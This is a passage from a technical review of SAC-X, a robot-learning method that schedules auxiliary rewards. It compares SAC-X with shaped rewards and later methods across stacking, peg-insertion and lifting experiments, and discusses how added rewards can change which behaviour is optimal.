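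Auxiliary tasks that don't choose the agent's actions can also be trained on a skewed sample of its experience. UNREAL is trained to predict the next reward from three recent images, and Jaderberg and colleagues choose the examples so that half of them contain a reward, however rare rewards are in the game. This sampling would distort an estimate of how much reward to expect, but the agent uses the predictor only to train its features, so the distortion doesn't directly affect the value estimates or the policy.

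The Intentional Unintentional Agent is closer to SAC-X, but its results directly challenge the idea of a scheduler. Cabi and colleagues tried letting several policies control the simulated fist by mixing them at random, switching whenever a policy earned its reward, or choosing according to the estimated values. Following the policy for one of the hardest tasks throughout worked better than any of these. Their explanation is that policies for easy tasks fill the replay buffer with easy experience, leaving too few examples of what the hard task needs.

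This problem should affect SAC-U as well, since it gives 13 of every 14 turns to auxiliary intentions. Yet on the arm's stacking task, both of SAC-X's schedulers did better than a version that always followed the stacking intention. Differences between the tasks may explain the different results. A fist sliding over a table bumps into blocks even when it moves badly, so the policy for the hard task can collect useful experience from the start. The arm has to grasp the cube and lift it, and a policy that can't do this yet collects almost no useful experience. Cabi and colleagues warned that their conclusion might not hold for other tasks, because each of their easier tasks was a step towards the harder ones.

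The learning algorithms also differed, as the Intentional Unintentional Agent used one-step value updates, whereas Riedmiller and colleagues used Retrace for all the versions they compared. Cabi and colleagues give no figures for the schedules they rejected, so the size of the disadvantage is unknown. Their objection is probably strongest late in training, when the arm can already do the easy tasks and more practice at them adds little. SAC-Q reduces the problem at that stage by giving most of the time to the external task.

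## What the robot experiments showed

In 2018, Riedmiller and colleagues tested SAC-X on four simulated tasks and then on two simpler ones with a real arm. They ran each simulated experiment with five random seeds and reported the median. The last column of the table gives results for a version without a scheduler, in which the policy for the external reward always controls the arm.

| Task | Auxiliary rewards | External rewards | SAC-Q (learned scheduler) | SAC-U (random scheduler) | No scheduler |
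|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cube on the block | 13 | 1 | Learned, fastest | Learned | Learned late, unreliably |
| Put a banana on the block | 13 | 1 | Learned | Learned, with poorer results | Not reported |
| Stack the two blocks in either order | 13 | 2 | Learned | Learned | Not reported |
| Put both blocks into a box with a lid | 15 | 4 | Learned | Put only one block in the box | Failed |

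### Stacking the cube

SAC-U stacked the cube well after about 5,000 episodes per arm, or 25 hours of simulated movement for each of the 36 arms and 900 hours in total. SAC-Q learned faster and ended up slightly better. Every run with either scheduler succeeded, but a method that worked only 70% of the time would still succeed in all five runs about one time in six.

DDPG never learned to stack, but it is a poor test of the scheduler because it also lacked the auxiliary rewards and used a different learning algorithm. The version without a scheduler is a better test because it differed from SAC-X only in which policies controlled the arm. It stacked the cube occasionally in the first half of training and learned the task late, with much more variation between runs than SAC-X. On this task, the auxiliary rewards helped more when the policies trained on them could move the arm.

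The agents learned the easier skills first, starting with touching the objects or avoiding them, then moving the cube, then holding it above the block, and finally stacking it. SAC-Q saved time by neglecting skills that rarely led to a stack, such as moving the green block or getting the red cube below it. By the end of training, its estimated return was highest for choosing the stacking intention in both halves of the episode, although some other pairs of intentions also led to stacks.

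In another experiment, Riedmiller and colleagues replaced the object positions in the policy's input with two camera images, each 48 by 48 pixels. SAC-Q learned more slowly but still learned to stack. Learning from images matters for real robots because they don't automatically know where objects are. However, the simulator still computed the stacking reward from exact information about which objects were touching.

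### The banana, both orders and the box

For the banana task, the experimenters replaced the red cube with a curved object 12 centimetres long. They kept the 13 auxiliary rewards and the test for a successful stack. Both schedulers learned the task, and SAC-Q's advantage was clearer than with the cube. Riedmiller and colleagues suggest that stacking a banana takes more fine-tuning, which SAC-Q allows by giving the stacking intention more time.

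This is their best evidence that auxiliary rewards carry over to a new object, since they changed no term, threshold or weight. But they tried only one new object, and it happened to suit the old thresholds. When the banana lies on the block, its centre is at most about 7 centimetres from the block's centre, within the 10-centimetre limit for "close". If a bottle 14 centimetres tall stood on the upright block, its centre would be 11 centimetres away, so the arm would get no reward for "above and close" when it stacked the bottle, and the designer might have to raise the limit.

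In the third task, the agent had to learn to put the red cube on the green block and also the green block on the red cube. This took 2,500 more episodes per arm than the first task. If the second order would have taken 5,000 episodes by itself, learning both together took a quarter fewer episodes than learning them separately.

When an episode began with the red cube already on the green block, the policy for the opposite order took the cube down, put it on the table and placed the green block on top of it. The policy had probably practiced this a lot, because whenever the scheduler chose one stacking intention for the first half of an episode and the other for the second half, the second intention could start with a finished stack in the wrong order. That intention also lost no reward by taking the stack apart, because it received none for the first order. An agent with a single policy and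 a bonus for either stack would have lost reward by doing so.

The clean-up task added a box with a lid. Its four external rewards were for opening the box, putting the red cube in it, putting the green block in it, and having both inside. The experimenters also added two auxiliary rewards, one for holding each object just above the box. Only SAC-Q learned to put both blocks in. One reason may be that SAC-U, which picks intentions at random, rarely practised putting in one block and then the other. With 19 intentions and two choices per episode, it picks the two single-block intentions, in either order, only about once in 180 episodes.

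The agent also had more help with this task than the phrase "sparse reward" suggests, because it was rewarded for opening the box and for putting in one block, which are both stages of putting in two. Riedmiller and colleagues count these as external tasks, but for the hardest task they served the same purpose as auxiliary rewards. The result shows that SAC-Q can complete a long task when each main stage has its own reward, but not that the general rewards for touching, moving and positioning objects would have been enough.

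### Lifting a block on a real arm

Before using the real arm, the researchers tried lifting and carrying a block in simulation with a single arm running in real time. SAC-X learned both tasks, but at that rate the real robot would have needed several days of non-stop practice. They therefore simplified the control so that the policy set only the hand's velocity in three directions and the movement of the fingers, instead of nine joint velocities.

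The lifting task had three auxiliary rewards, for opening the fingers, closing them and bringing the hand near the block. (Some rewards on the real arm also varied smoothly with distance, which the next section discusses.) SAC-Q learned to lift the block after about 1,200 episodes, or ten hours, and then succeeded in all of about 50 test trials. With that many trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%.

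The second task was to bring the block to given locations, with extra rewards for reaching them. The arm learned several ways of doing this, sometimes dragging or pushing the block with one finger and sometimes lifting and carrying it. It also corrected the block's position after placing it badly, and moved its hand away when it finished. Riedmiller and colleagues don't give a success rate for this task.

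They also ran no other method on the real arm, so it isn't clear how much the scheduler contributed, and lifting may not have needed one. In Popov and colleagues' brick experiments, a simulated arm learned to lift a brick from a sparse reward alone, and the first agents succeeded after the equivalent of about four hours. The simulated arm had a more complicated hand to control but only had to raise the brick 3 centimetres, compared with 7.5 centimetres for the full reward on the real arm. The real-arm experiment shows that SAC-X can learn a useful skill in a practical amount of time, but it doesn't show that a simpler method would have failed.

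### How much data a shaped reward needs

In 2018, Riedmiller and colleagues compared SAC-X with methods that also had to find the sparse reward, and showed that practising auxiliary skills makes that reward much easier to find. They did not compare SAC-X with an agent trained on a shaped reward, so their claim that it is preferable to shaping rests on an argument about retuning and bias.

The closest available comparison is with the composite reward that Popov and colleagues had designed for stacking bricks the year before. SAC-U needed about

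$$5{,}000 \text{ episodes} \times 360 \text{ steps} \times 36 \text{ arms} \approx 65 \text{ million steps}$$

to stack the cube well, while the composite reward needed fewer than 10 million. Both studies used a simulated Jaco arm with nine joint velocities and steps of 50 milliseconds. Taken at face value, the shaped reward needed less than a sixth of the data.

Several differences make this ratio unreliable. The most important is that Riedmiller and colleagues deliberately used more data to save time. With 36 arms running at once, experience arrives quickly, and the learning programs may use each step only a few times. Popov and colleagues instead reduced the amount of experience needed by updating their networks many times per step.

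Vezzani and colleagues later saw the same effect in their peg experiments with SAC-X. Their 64 simulated arms needed about ten times as many episodes as their single real arm. They calculated that the simulated system used each step only half as often, which they thought explained a factor of two. They attributed the rest of the gap to the simulator, in which objects sometimes behaved unrealistically when they touched. A version of SAC-X designed to use less data might therefore have needed far fewer than 65 million steps to stack the cube.

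The tasks differed too. Popov and colleagues' arm stacked Lego bricks, while the SAC-X arm stacked smooth blocks, with different starting positions and tests of success. Popov and colleagues also used episodes of 150 steps instead of 360, so an arm that had knocked its brick out of reach wasted less time before the next attempt. SAC-X learned 13 other skills from the same data, but that effort is wasted if the designer doesn't want them.

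The comparison also leaves out the data used to find a good reward. The 10 million steps are for one agent trained with the final composite reward, and don't include training with the earlier rewards that led to bad grasps and flipped bricks. If a designer needed seven runs of 10 million steps to find a working reward, the total would exceed SAC-X's 65 million. The SAC-X figure also excludes any runs the researchers may have used to choose their auxiliary rewards. Shaping seems to need less data for a single task if the designer gets the reward right quickly, but that advantage could disappear after a few failed versions or a change of object.

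### The same hints, added up or kept apart

A more direct test would give two agents the same hints, adding them into a single reward for one agent and keeping them separate for the other. Vezzani and colleagues ran a similar test on the peg task in 2020. It is the only direct comparison with a shaped reward covered here. SAC-X did better, though the shaped reward was not carefully tuned.

The experiments used a Sawyer arm with a two-fingered gripper. The peg had a rectangular handle and a star-shaped tip, and it lay in a basket 20 centimetres square with sloping sides. After a fall, the peg could come to rest with the star in either of two orientations, only one of which fitted the hole. The gripper could turn only around a vertical axis, so it couldn't roll the peg over while holding it. If the peg lay the wrong way, the arm had to find another way to turn it, and none of the rewards was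 specifically for doing this.

The designers wrote six rewards for skills: reaching the peg, opening the fingers, grasping, lifting, pushing the peg towards the hole and lining up its long axis with the hole. A seventh reward was for insertion. For the shaped baseline, they averaged all seven:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{7}\,(R_{\text{reach}} + R_{\text{open}} + R_{\text{grasp}} + R_{\text{lift}} + R_{\text{push}} + R_{\text{align}} + R_{\text{insert}})$$

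The researchers trained one agent, with a single policy, on this total using maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), an established off-policy algorithm. The other agent used SAC-Q, with the six skill rewards as auxiliary rewards and insertion as the external reward.

The MPO agent never learned the task, either in simulation or in ten days on the real arm. It learned to reach the peg and push it towards the hole, then stopped improving. The researchers also tried removing the reward for opening the fingers, because it partly conflicts with the reward for grasping, but this didn't help.

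The SAC-X agent inserted the peg for the first time after 5,000 episodes, or nearly five days on the real arm. After 21,000 episodes and about three weeks, it succeeded in 85% of attempts when the peg started in the right orientation and 73% when it had to be turned. The researchers then trained a new agent that could also learn from the first agent's recorded data. The new agent made its first insertion after half a day of new practice and eventually succeeded in 90% of attempts from either orientation.

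The agent learned two ways to turn the peg that the designers hadn't planned. It could pick the peg up and drop it, preferably on one of the slopes, until the peg landed the right way. It could also poke the points of the star until the peg flipped over. Poking was slower and sometimes pressed hard enough to trigger a safety stop, so the agent gradually switched to dropping.

Under the averaged reward, the arm would have lost its rewards for grasping and lifting if it dropped the peg, as with letting go of the brick in the Lego experiments. The SAC-X insertion policy wasn't rewarded for grasping or lifting. This difference probably doesn't explain why MPO failed, because its agent never reached the point of choosing between holding the peg and dropping it.

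The comparison has other weaknesses. The SAC-X agent used larger networks and a different kind of policy, which combined a few movement components shared by all the tasks. Some of its advantage may have come from that policy rather than from keeping the rewards apart. The shaped reward gave all seven terms equal weight, and Vezzani and colleagues describe only one attempt to improve it. They acknowledge that a better shaped reward might have worked, but note that each trial on the real arm could take days or weeks. They also ran each method only once from scratch on the real arm, though the three simulated runs of each agreed with the result.

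The study therefore supports only the conclusion that an untuned set of hints helped SAC-X but was not enough for a single policy trained on their average. Being able to use untuned hints is an advantage for a designer who can't run many trials. It remains open whether SAC-X would also beat a carefully tuned reward.

### Later tests of the scheduler

Ablett, Chan and Kelly (2023) at the University of Toronto later tested scheduling in *Learning from Guided Play*, using rewards learned from demonstrations instead of hand-written ones. For each skill, a program learned to tell the demonstrations from the robot's own behaviour, and rewarded the robot for behaviour that looked like a demonstration.

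On a simulated stacking task, every version with a scheduler did better than one that always used the main policy. This agrees with the 2018 result, despite a different arm, learning algorithm and source of rewards. But a random scheduler weighted toward the main task learned slightly faster than a scheduler that learned from results. SAC-Q's advantage over SAC-U in 2018 may therefore have come partly from spending more time on the main task, and a fixed preference for that task might have worked as well, at least for stacking.

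In a second study from the same group, *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (Ablett, Chan and colleagues, 2024), the robot learned only from examples of finished states. To teach it to open a drawer, the researchers recorded 50 examples of an open drawer and 50 for each auxiliary task, such as grasping the handle. Recording them took less than a minute. A real Panda arm then learned to open the drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200.

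Without auxiliary tasks, the same basic method learned neither task. The 2018 real-arm experiments did not include this comparison. The comparison isn't perfect, because the successful version also had a penalty that kept its value estimates from growing too large. The tasks were also fairly simple to control, because the hand could move in only one or two directions.

Ablett and colleagues also tested SAC-X with ordinary sparse rewards on two harder simulated tasks. The arm had to take apart a stack of two blocks and rebuild it in the other order in one task, and fit a block into a slot with less than a millimetre to spare in the other. SAC-X learned neither task, while the version with examples learned both. The group had used SAC-X to train the expert policies for similar tasks in its 2023 study, so it can evidently learn them under some conditions. Still, its failure here shows that a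 few sensible auxiliary rewards don't guarantee success with a sparse external reward.

Neither Toronto study compared scheduling with a hand-designed dense reward. A brief literature search found no such comparison after 2020 and no use of scheduled auxiliary rewards on a real robot after the drawer and door experiments, but the search was too limited to rule either out.

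## How much task knowledge the auxiliary rewards still contain

A designer who uses SAC-X doesn't have to weight the auxiliary rewards against the task reward, but someone still has to write the auxiliary rewards. Riedmiller and colleagues hoped to reduce the task-specific knowledge that this takes. They describe their auxiliary rewards as general and state that they used the same set for all their simulated tasks. They did use the same set for the cube, the banana and stacking in either order, but they added rewards for the box. For the real arm, they replaced most of the set.

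### Rewards written for one task

The clean-up task had two new auxiliary rewards, one for holding each block above and close to the box. Applying all nine original position rewards to each block and the box would have added 18 rewards, including some for holding a block to the left of the box. The researchers rewarded only the position a block is in just before the arm drops it into the box. That was sensible, but it took the same kind of knowledge as writing the stages of a composite reward.

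The real arm had no touch sensors, so the researchers dropped the touch rewards. None of the three auxiliary rewards they used for lifting, two for the fingers and one for the hand's nearness to the block, is among the 13 from the simulator. To shorten training, they also made the nearness reward vary with distance:

$$r_{\text{near}} = \begin{cases} 1.5 & \text{if } d < \varepsilon \\ 1 - \tanh^2(d/10) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

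Here $d$ is the distance between the hand and the block, presumably in centimetres, and ε is 1 or 2 centimetres (the supplement gives both figures). The arm's reward per step is about 0.07 at 20 centimetres, 0.42 at 10 and 0.79 at 5, so every movement towards the block raises it.

Even the external reward for lifting had a slope. With $h$ for the height of the block's lowest point in centimetres, it was

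$$r_{\text{lift}} = \begin{cases} 1.5 & \text{if } h > 7.5 \\ h/7.5 & \text{if } 0.5 \le h \le 7.5 \\ 0 & \text{if } h < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The real arm already earned 0.4 per step when it raised the block by 3 centimetres. It therefore had an easier exploration problem than the simulated arm, which earned nothing until it had finished a stack.

For the task of bringing the block to a target, Riedmiller and colleagues added four more rewards. Two were for having the block within 10 and within 1.5 centimetres of the target, and two were for having it within 10 and within 2 centimetres of a point 6 centimetres above the target. These rewards describe a route in which the arm carries the block over the target and then lowers it. But a designer's ideas about how to do a task are less restrictive when they are in separate rewards. The arm was free to ignore the route, and sometimes pushed the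 block across the table with one finger.

The auxiliary rewards for the peg task were more specific. Vezzani and colleagues based them on the 2018 rewards but set new tolerances. The reaching reward was highest when the hand was within about 5.5 centimetres of the peg's handle horizontally and 2 centimetres vertically. The lifting reward increased steadily as the peg rose from 8 to 18 centimetres. Two of the six rewards, for pushing the peg towards the hole and lining it up, make sense only for a task with a hole. All six varied smoothly at least in part. None of them rewarded turning the peg over, however, so auxiliary rewards can contain a lot of task knowledge without containing the whole solution.

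Ablett and colleagues also used dense rewards when training the expert policies for their 2023 study with SAC-X. Learning still stalled on the harder tasks when they started from scratch. They solved this by first training a model to move an object, then continuing from that model on each task.

Rewards for relations such as "close" and "above" also depend on the objects' positions, which take extra equipment to measure on a real robot. Vezzani and colleagues attached printed markers to the peg and tracked them with three cameras. Riedmiller and colleagues defined their relations so that a program could, in principle, compute them from two camera images, but the program would still have to find each object in the images.

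### What a larger set costs

A designer could try to avoid these choices by including every reward of the published kinds. For $n$ objects, that means two touch rewards, $n$ movement rewards and nine rewards for each pair of objects:

$$2 + n + 9\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

The table shows how quickly this number grows, and with it the number of sequences a scheduler can choose from if there is one external reward. The figures are calculated from the published list, not taken from experiments.

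| Objects | Auxiliary rewards | Sequences of two intentions | Sequences of three intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 196 | 2,744 |
| 3 | 32 | 1,089 | 35,937 |
| 4 | 60 | 3,721 | 226,981 |

With four objects, a random scheduler would give the external intention one turn in 61. If the task involved only two of the objects, most of the other turns would go to practising with objects that don't matter.

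Wulfmeier, Byravan and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Matters*, measured the effect of adding more auxiliary rewards on simulated lifting, stacking and pushing. They generated the rewards automatically. A neural network reduced each camera image to a few numbers, and each number produced two rewards, one for maximizing it and one for minimizing it. The agents learned the main task more slowly with 32 auxiliary rewards (from 16 numbers) than with 4 (from 2 numbers), even though every intention could learn from all the data. A learned scheduler helped more as the set grew, but didn't eliminate the slowdown.

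The kind of network also mattered. Some networks produced numbers that each described one thing, such as the position of one object, and these led to useful practice. Others mixed several aspects of the scene into each number. The arm had trouble controlling these mixed numbers and did poorly on the main task.

This method still relied on people who knew the task. Wulfmeier and colleagues trained the networks in advance on data from an agent that had learned to stack, which they list among the biggest shortcomings of their work. They also selected the networks most relevant to the tasks from those with interpretable numbers, so the 4-reward sets may have done well partly because someone had chosen them carefully. The researchers write that "no principled recipe currently exists" for choosing auxiliary tasks in general.

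### Rewards from raw sensor readings

In *Simple Sensor Intentions for Exploration*, published two years after SAC-X, Hertweck, Riedmiller and colleagues tried to remove most of the task knowledge from the auxiliary rewards. Their rewards train the robot to change its sensor readings and don't refer to blocks, lifting or stacking. They assumed that a deliberate change in a sensor reading usually means a change in the world.

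Let $z_t$ be a sensor reading at step $t$, with a known range from $z_{\min}$ to $z_{\max}$. One kind of reward is for bringing the reading close to a target $\hat z$:

$$r_t = 1 - \frac{|z_t - \hat z|}{z_{\max} - z_{\min}}$$

In the experiments, the target was always the lowest or the highest possible reading. The other kind of reward is for changing the reading:

$$r_t = \alpha\,\frac{z_t - z_{t-1}}{z_{\max} - z_{\min}}$$

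With α = 1 the robot receives a positive reward when the reading increases, and with α = −1 when it decreases. In both cases, an equal change in the opposite direction gives a negative reward of the same size.

These formulas work on single numbers, such as a joint angle or a touch sensor reading. To apply them to camera images, the researchers reduced each image to two numbers, the average horizontal and vertical positions of all pixels of a chosen colour. If a green block covers columns 20 to 29 of an image with 64 columns, numbered from 0, its average horizontal position is 24.5. That is 38.5 columns from the last column, so the reward for reaching the right edge is 1 − 38.5/63, or about 0.39. If the arm pushes the block 20 columns to the right, the reward rises to about 0.71. Each colour gives four auxiliary rewards, one for each edge of the image, and the arm can earn one of them by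 lifting the block.

These auxiliary rewards are dense, and their scales needed adjusting. An arm that holds a reading at its target for a full turn of 200 steps earns 200, while moving the reading from the middle of its range to the end earns only 0.5 under the second formula. The researchers therefore scaled up the rewards for change, in effect by a factor of 400, so that both kinds had similar totals. The factor comes from a single calculation based on the length of a turn, not a search for the right weights, but without it the choice of formula would also have changed the scale of the rewards.

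### Results with simple sensor intentions

The researchers used a Sawyer arm and a small basket, as in the peg task. For the lifting task, the external reward was 1 when the gripper held something at least 15 centimetres up. The agent received camera images and readings from the arm, but not the block's position.

In simulation, the arm learned to lift the block deliberately after about 2,000 episodes on each of 64 simulated arms, and reached its final performance after about 4,000. Without auxiliary rewards, it never learned. In this second comparison with shaping, after the peg experiment, an agent with a shaped reward for reaching and grasping learned faster than either version of the new method. However, the agents received different hints. The shaped reward used the block's exact position, and Hertweck and colleagues note that it took considerable effort to design.

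Stacking one block on another took about 20,000 episodes per simulated arm. If each episode ran for its full 30 seconds, that is about 10,700 hours of movement across all the arms, compared with 900 hours for SAC-U in 2018. Learning from images explains part of the difference, because the 2018 policy received the objects' positions.

With six auxiliary rewards, four based on colour and two on touch, a real arm learned to lift a block in about 9,000 episodes, or six days. The real arm in the 2018 experiments had needed only ten hours, with rewards written for the task and a slope in the lifting reward. The robots, inputs and required heights differed, so the ratio means little, but we would expect a robot to need more practice when its rewards contain less knowledge of the task.

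The best evidence that the auxiliary rewards are general comes from a different task. The researchers hung a ball from the arm on a 40-centimetre string and fixed a cup to its wrist. The arm had to swing the ball up and catch it. With the same four kinds of colour reward, it learned to do so in about 4,000 episodes, or three days. Someone designing a shaped reward for this task would have had to think about timing and swinging, which have nothing to do with grasping a block. But the external reward still needed a motion-capture system to detect a catch, and the team made the cup out of net so that the cameras could see the ball inside.

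### How far the designer can be wrong

Hertweck and colleagues also varied the set-up to see which choices mattered. The simulated arm learned to lift the block with each of three camera angles, although at different speeds. It also learned with two blocks of the same colour, and with a small part of the basket matching the block's colour. The method failed once too much of the background matched. The agent then moved the average position of the coloured pixels by covering some of them with its arm, and never learned to handle the block.

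Removing the penalty for changes in the wrong direction led to a similar trick. The agent moved its gripper back and forth in front of the camera, hiding and revealing the block, and collected a reward each time the average position moved the right way. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle rode in circles because of the same fault. A badly written auxiliary reward can still produce useless practice, even with separate policies.

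The colour still depended on the task, because the researchers picked the range to match the object the arm had to move. When they instead added up the rewards for many colours, the simulated arm learned to lift blocks whose colour changed in every episode. On the real robot, the researchers repeatedly replaced the block with objects of other colours and shapes. Success dropped after each change and then recovered with practice, and the researchers did not have to change the reward. This supports the claim that auxiliary rewards can carry over to new objects better than the single banana did.

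In another test, the researchers used 22 auxiliary rewards for touch, colour and every joint of the arm and gripper. With a learned scheduler, the arm still managed the lifting task. Useless rewards also did little harm in the four-reward version. The block usually lay low in the camera image, so the arm could earn little from the reward for moving it lower, but it still learned to lift.

### Subtasks proposed by a language model

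Another way to reduce the designer's work is to have a language model choose the subtasks. *LEACL* (Heravi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) did this for simulated tasks such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. Given a description of the task, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, writes a list of subtasks and turns each into a formal test, for example whether a drawer is open by more than 30 centimetres. The robot gets a reward of 1 when it passes the test and 0 otherwise.

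The language model also finds ways to make each subtask easier. For opening a drawer, it might vary the cabinet's position and how far the drawer has to open. It orders some of these variations by difficulty, and a separate algorithm selects from them during training. The robot learns the subtasks one after another, so LEACL has no counterpart to SAC-X's scheduler, which mixes skills within an episode.

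The table shows average success rates from five training runs. The two columns without a curriculum of easier variations are for subtasks that people defined.

| Task | Subtasks, sparse rewards, no curriculum | Subtasks, dense rewards, no curriculum | LEACL | Curriculum designed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Put a bowl on a plate | 11.8% | 71.0% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
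| Put ketchup in a basket | 0% | 29.8% | 89.4% | 86.3% |
| Turn on a stove and put a pot on it | 8.2% | 21.1% | 60.6% | 79.7% |
| Put a mug in a microwave and close it | 0% | 0% | 75.9% | 89.0% |

For the bowl, the paper's text gives 32.8% instead of 11.8% for sparse rewards without a curriculum. An agent rewarded only for completing the full task never succeeded.

Dividing a task into sparsely rewarded stages was therefore not enough, because the arm could learn to reach the drawer and still fail to find the reward for grasping its handle. Easier variations of the task let it find such rewards, as starting closer to the goal did in Popov and colleagues' brick experiments.

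LEACL also did better than hand-designed dense rewards on four of the five tasks, but the agents with dense rewards had no easier variations to practise on, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the reward. On the bowl task, the results with dense rewards varied so much between runs that LEACL's advantage is uncertain.

Heravi and colleagues' observations about designing dense rewards are more directly relevant to retuning. Basing the lifting reward on the height of the gripper instead of the object noticeably changed the robot's behaviour. They also warn that a reward that works for a bowl may be counterproductive for a ketchup bottle, though they give no separate measurements for this. The warning is similar to what Riedmiller and colleagues predicted about the banana.

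The language model could choose only from a list of tests that people had written. The researchers had extended an existing list with adjustable versions of tests, such as one for how far a drawer is open. They consider the need for such a list a major limitation. If a task depended on something the list didn't cover, such as which way up a peg was lying, someone would have to write a new test. A more capable language model might choose better subtasks, but it would still need a program to check them.

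A model that interprets images could do some of that checking. According to *Beyond Pixels* (2026), scores from vision-language models are useful for coarse judgements but less reliable as dense rewards, because small inconsistencies from one moment to the next can misdirect exploration. A sparse auxiliary reward needs only a coarse judgement, such as whether the block is above the box, so it may suit these models. *MARVL* (2026) tested guidance from such models on eight Meta-World tasks. Agents did as well as with the benchmark's hand-designed dense rewards at pressing a button and closing a window, and better at pushing an object and opening a door.

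### What is left to tune

SAC-X removes the need to weight the auxiliary rewards against the task reward, but the designer still has to choose which auxiliary rewards to include and set their distances, tolerances and scales.

The amount of work left for designers depends on whether the object or the task changes. When only the object changed, as with the banana and the objects that the real arm learned to lift, the designers could keep their auxiliary rewards. When the task changed, they usually had to make new choices, and they wrote two rewards for the box, four for the target position and six for the peg. Simple sensor intentions needed the fewest changes, but a designer still had to select sensors and colours, and the robot needed much more practice.

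For a new task, much of the tuning now goes into choosing auxiliary rewards instead of weighting shaping terms. This is probably still an improvement, because an unnecessary auxiliary reward mostly wastes training time, while a badly weighted shaping term can make the wrong behaviour optimal. But the effort is hard to compare, since publications mostly describe the sets of auxiliary rewards that worked. A fairer test would be to fix one set in advance, train SAC-X with it on all 50 Meta-World tasks, and count how many it learns.

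## How auxiliary rewards can pull behaviour away from the external goal

A designer can add the auxiliary rewards from SAC-X to the external reward or give each reward its own policy. Adding them can change which behaviour earns the most reward, so a robot arm that learns perfectly may still do the wrong thing. Separate policies leave the best behaviour for the external reward unchanged, but the arm may still fail to learn it.

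### Thirteen rewards in one sum

Suppose a designer multiplies each of the 13 auxiliary rewards from the simulated stacking task by a weight $w$, adds the results to the stacking reward and trains a single policy on the total. (Riedmiller and colleagues did not do this.) Once the arm has lifted the cube, it can hold the cube still directly above the block, or stack it and withdraw. Assume that the hand touches nothing except the cube.

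While the arm holds the cube directly above the block, it earns the rewards for "touch", "close", "above" and "above and close", or $4w$ per step. When it has stacked the cube, it loses the reward for touching but gains the one for touching nothing. It keeps the other three and also earns the external reward of 1, for a total of $4w + 1$. Stacking therefore earns more than holding, whatever the weight $w$.

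That result depends on the reward for touching nothing, which seems to have little to do with stacking. Without that reward, a finished stack earns only $3w + 1$, and holding the cube earns more if $w$ is more than 1.

The arm can earn even more by holding the cube above the block and far enough to one side that no part of it is over the block. The arm then also earns "left" and "left and close", or the same pair for the right. The cube can still count as "close" because the centres of the two objects can be as little as 7 to 9 centimetres apart, and the limit is 10. A stacked cube can't earn this pair because it has to rest on the block. With the full list, holding the cube off to one side earns $6w$. If $w$ is above ½, this is more than a stack earns.

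| Auxiliary rewards in the sum | Best way of holding the cube still | Finished stack | Holding is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 6w | 4w + 1 | w > ½ |
| All except "touching nothing" | 6w | 3w + 1 | w > ⅓ |
| All except the four for left and right | 4w | 4w + 1 | Never |
| All except these five | 4w | 3w + 1 | w > 1 |

None of these rewards discourages stacking, and each rewards something a stacking arm might reasonably practise. The best behaviour depends on how many of them the arm can earn at once in each position. If the designer completed the list with rewards for "in front" and "behind", the arm could earn $8w$ by holding the cube diagonally off one corner of the block, provided the block was lined up with the table. A weight of 0.4, which would have been safe with the original list, would no longer be safe.

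The assumption about the hand matters too. If the arm could press a finger on the tabletop after stacking the cube, it would earn the touch reward again, and stacking would be better at any weight in the last row of the table. The comparison also leaves out the time needed to let go and the risk of dropping the cube, both of which can make holding it more attractive.

A weight of 0.1 would avoid the problem here, since a stack would earn 1.4 per step and holding at most 0.6. But a weight that is safe for one task may be too small to help with another. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, found this with a different extra reward, a bonus for seeing something new. They trained agents on 61 Atari games, using the single weight that worked best across all of them. An agent with the bonus had a 49% chance of outscoring one without it,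 so the bonus hurt about as often as it helped. When they tried several weights on a smaller selection of games, making the bonus about as large as the game's own reward greatly improved the results in *James Bond* but worsened them in *Yars' Revenge*.

Robot tasks show a similar pattern. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) compared training methods on 29 simulated tasks, most of them for pairs of robot hands. Each task came with a hand-designed reward. Agents trained on the sum of that reward and the external reward did slightly worse than agents trained on the hand-designed reward alone. Lee et al. suspect that no single weight suited all the tasks. Potential-based shaping, which can't change which policies are optimal, did no better than the external reward alone.

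### Fading the extra reward

One remedy is to reduce the weight of the extra reward to zero during training, so that the best behaviour is again the one that earns the most external reward. The arm still has to find that behaviour. If it has learned to hold the cube beside the block, it will earn nothing once the extra reward is gone. It will then have to stack the cube by chance before it can learn to do so deliberately, though this is easier because it is already holding the cube.

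Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, tested a simple version called Dense2Sparse. A simulated arm had to lift a block, and a neural network estimated the block's position from a camera image, with an average error of about 1.4 centimetres. The arm first received a dense reward based on this estimate, then a sparser reward after a preset number of episodes. It succeeded in 99% of attempts, compared with 65% with the dense reward throughout and 60% with only the sparser one.

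The Dense2Sparse experiment shows that fading out a dense reward can remove the effect of a noisy measurement, but it didn't test whether fading can correct a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. Another agent kept the dense reward throughout, calculated from the block's exact position, and did as well as Dense2Sparse. The trouble therefore came from errors in the position estimate, not from the dense reward itself. The sparser reward also still contained hints, since it gave 1 for touching the block, 1.25 for grasping it and 2.25 for lifting it.

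A preset schedule also assumes that the designer knows when the robot will stop needing help. Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *LAGEA*, tie the weight to the robot's progress instead. In their method, a vision-language model looks at images from each episode and describes what went wrong. A program turns this description and the estimated distance from the goal into an extra reward with the weight

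$$\rho = \rho_{\min} + (\rho_{\max} - \rho_{\min})(1 - P)$$

where $P$ measures progress from 0 to 1. The program adds the extra reward only at steps where the robot has not achieved the goal, so the robot can't collect it while the task is complete.

The method succeeded in 70.4% of attempts on average across ten Meta-World tasks with varying goal positions, compared with 64.6% for the best earlier method in the comparison and 49.8% for an agent with only the sparse reward. The robot still almost never picked up an object and placed it at the goal, and it never inserted the peg. In a separate test on a few tasks, removing the adaptive weight or either part of the extra reward lowered success by at least 19%.

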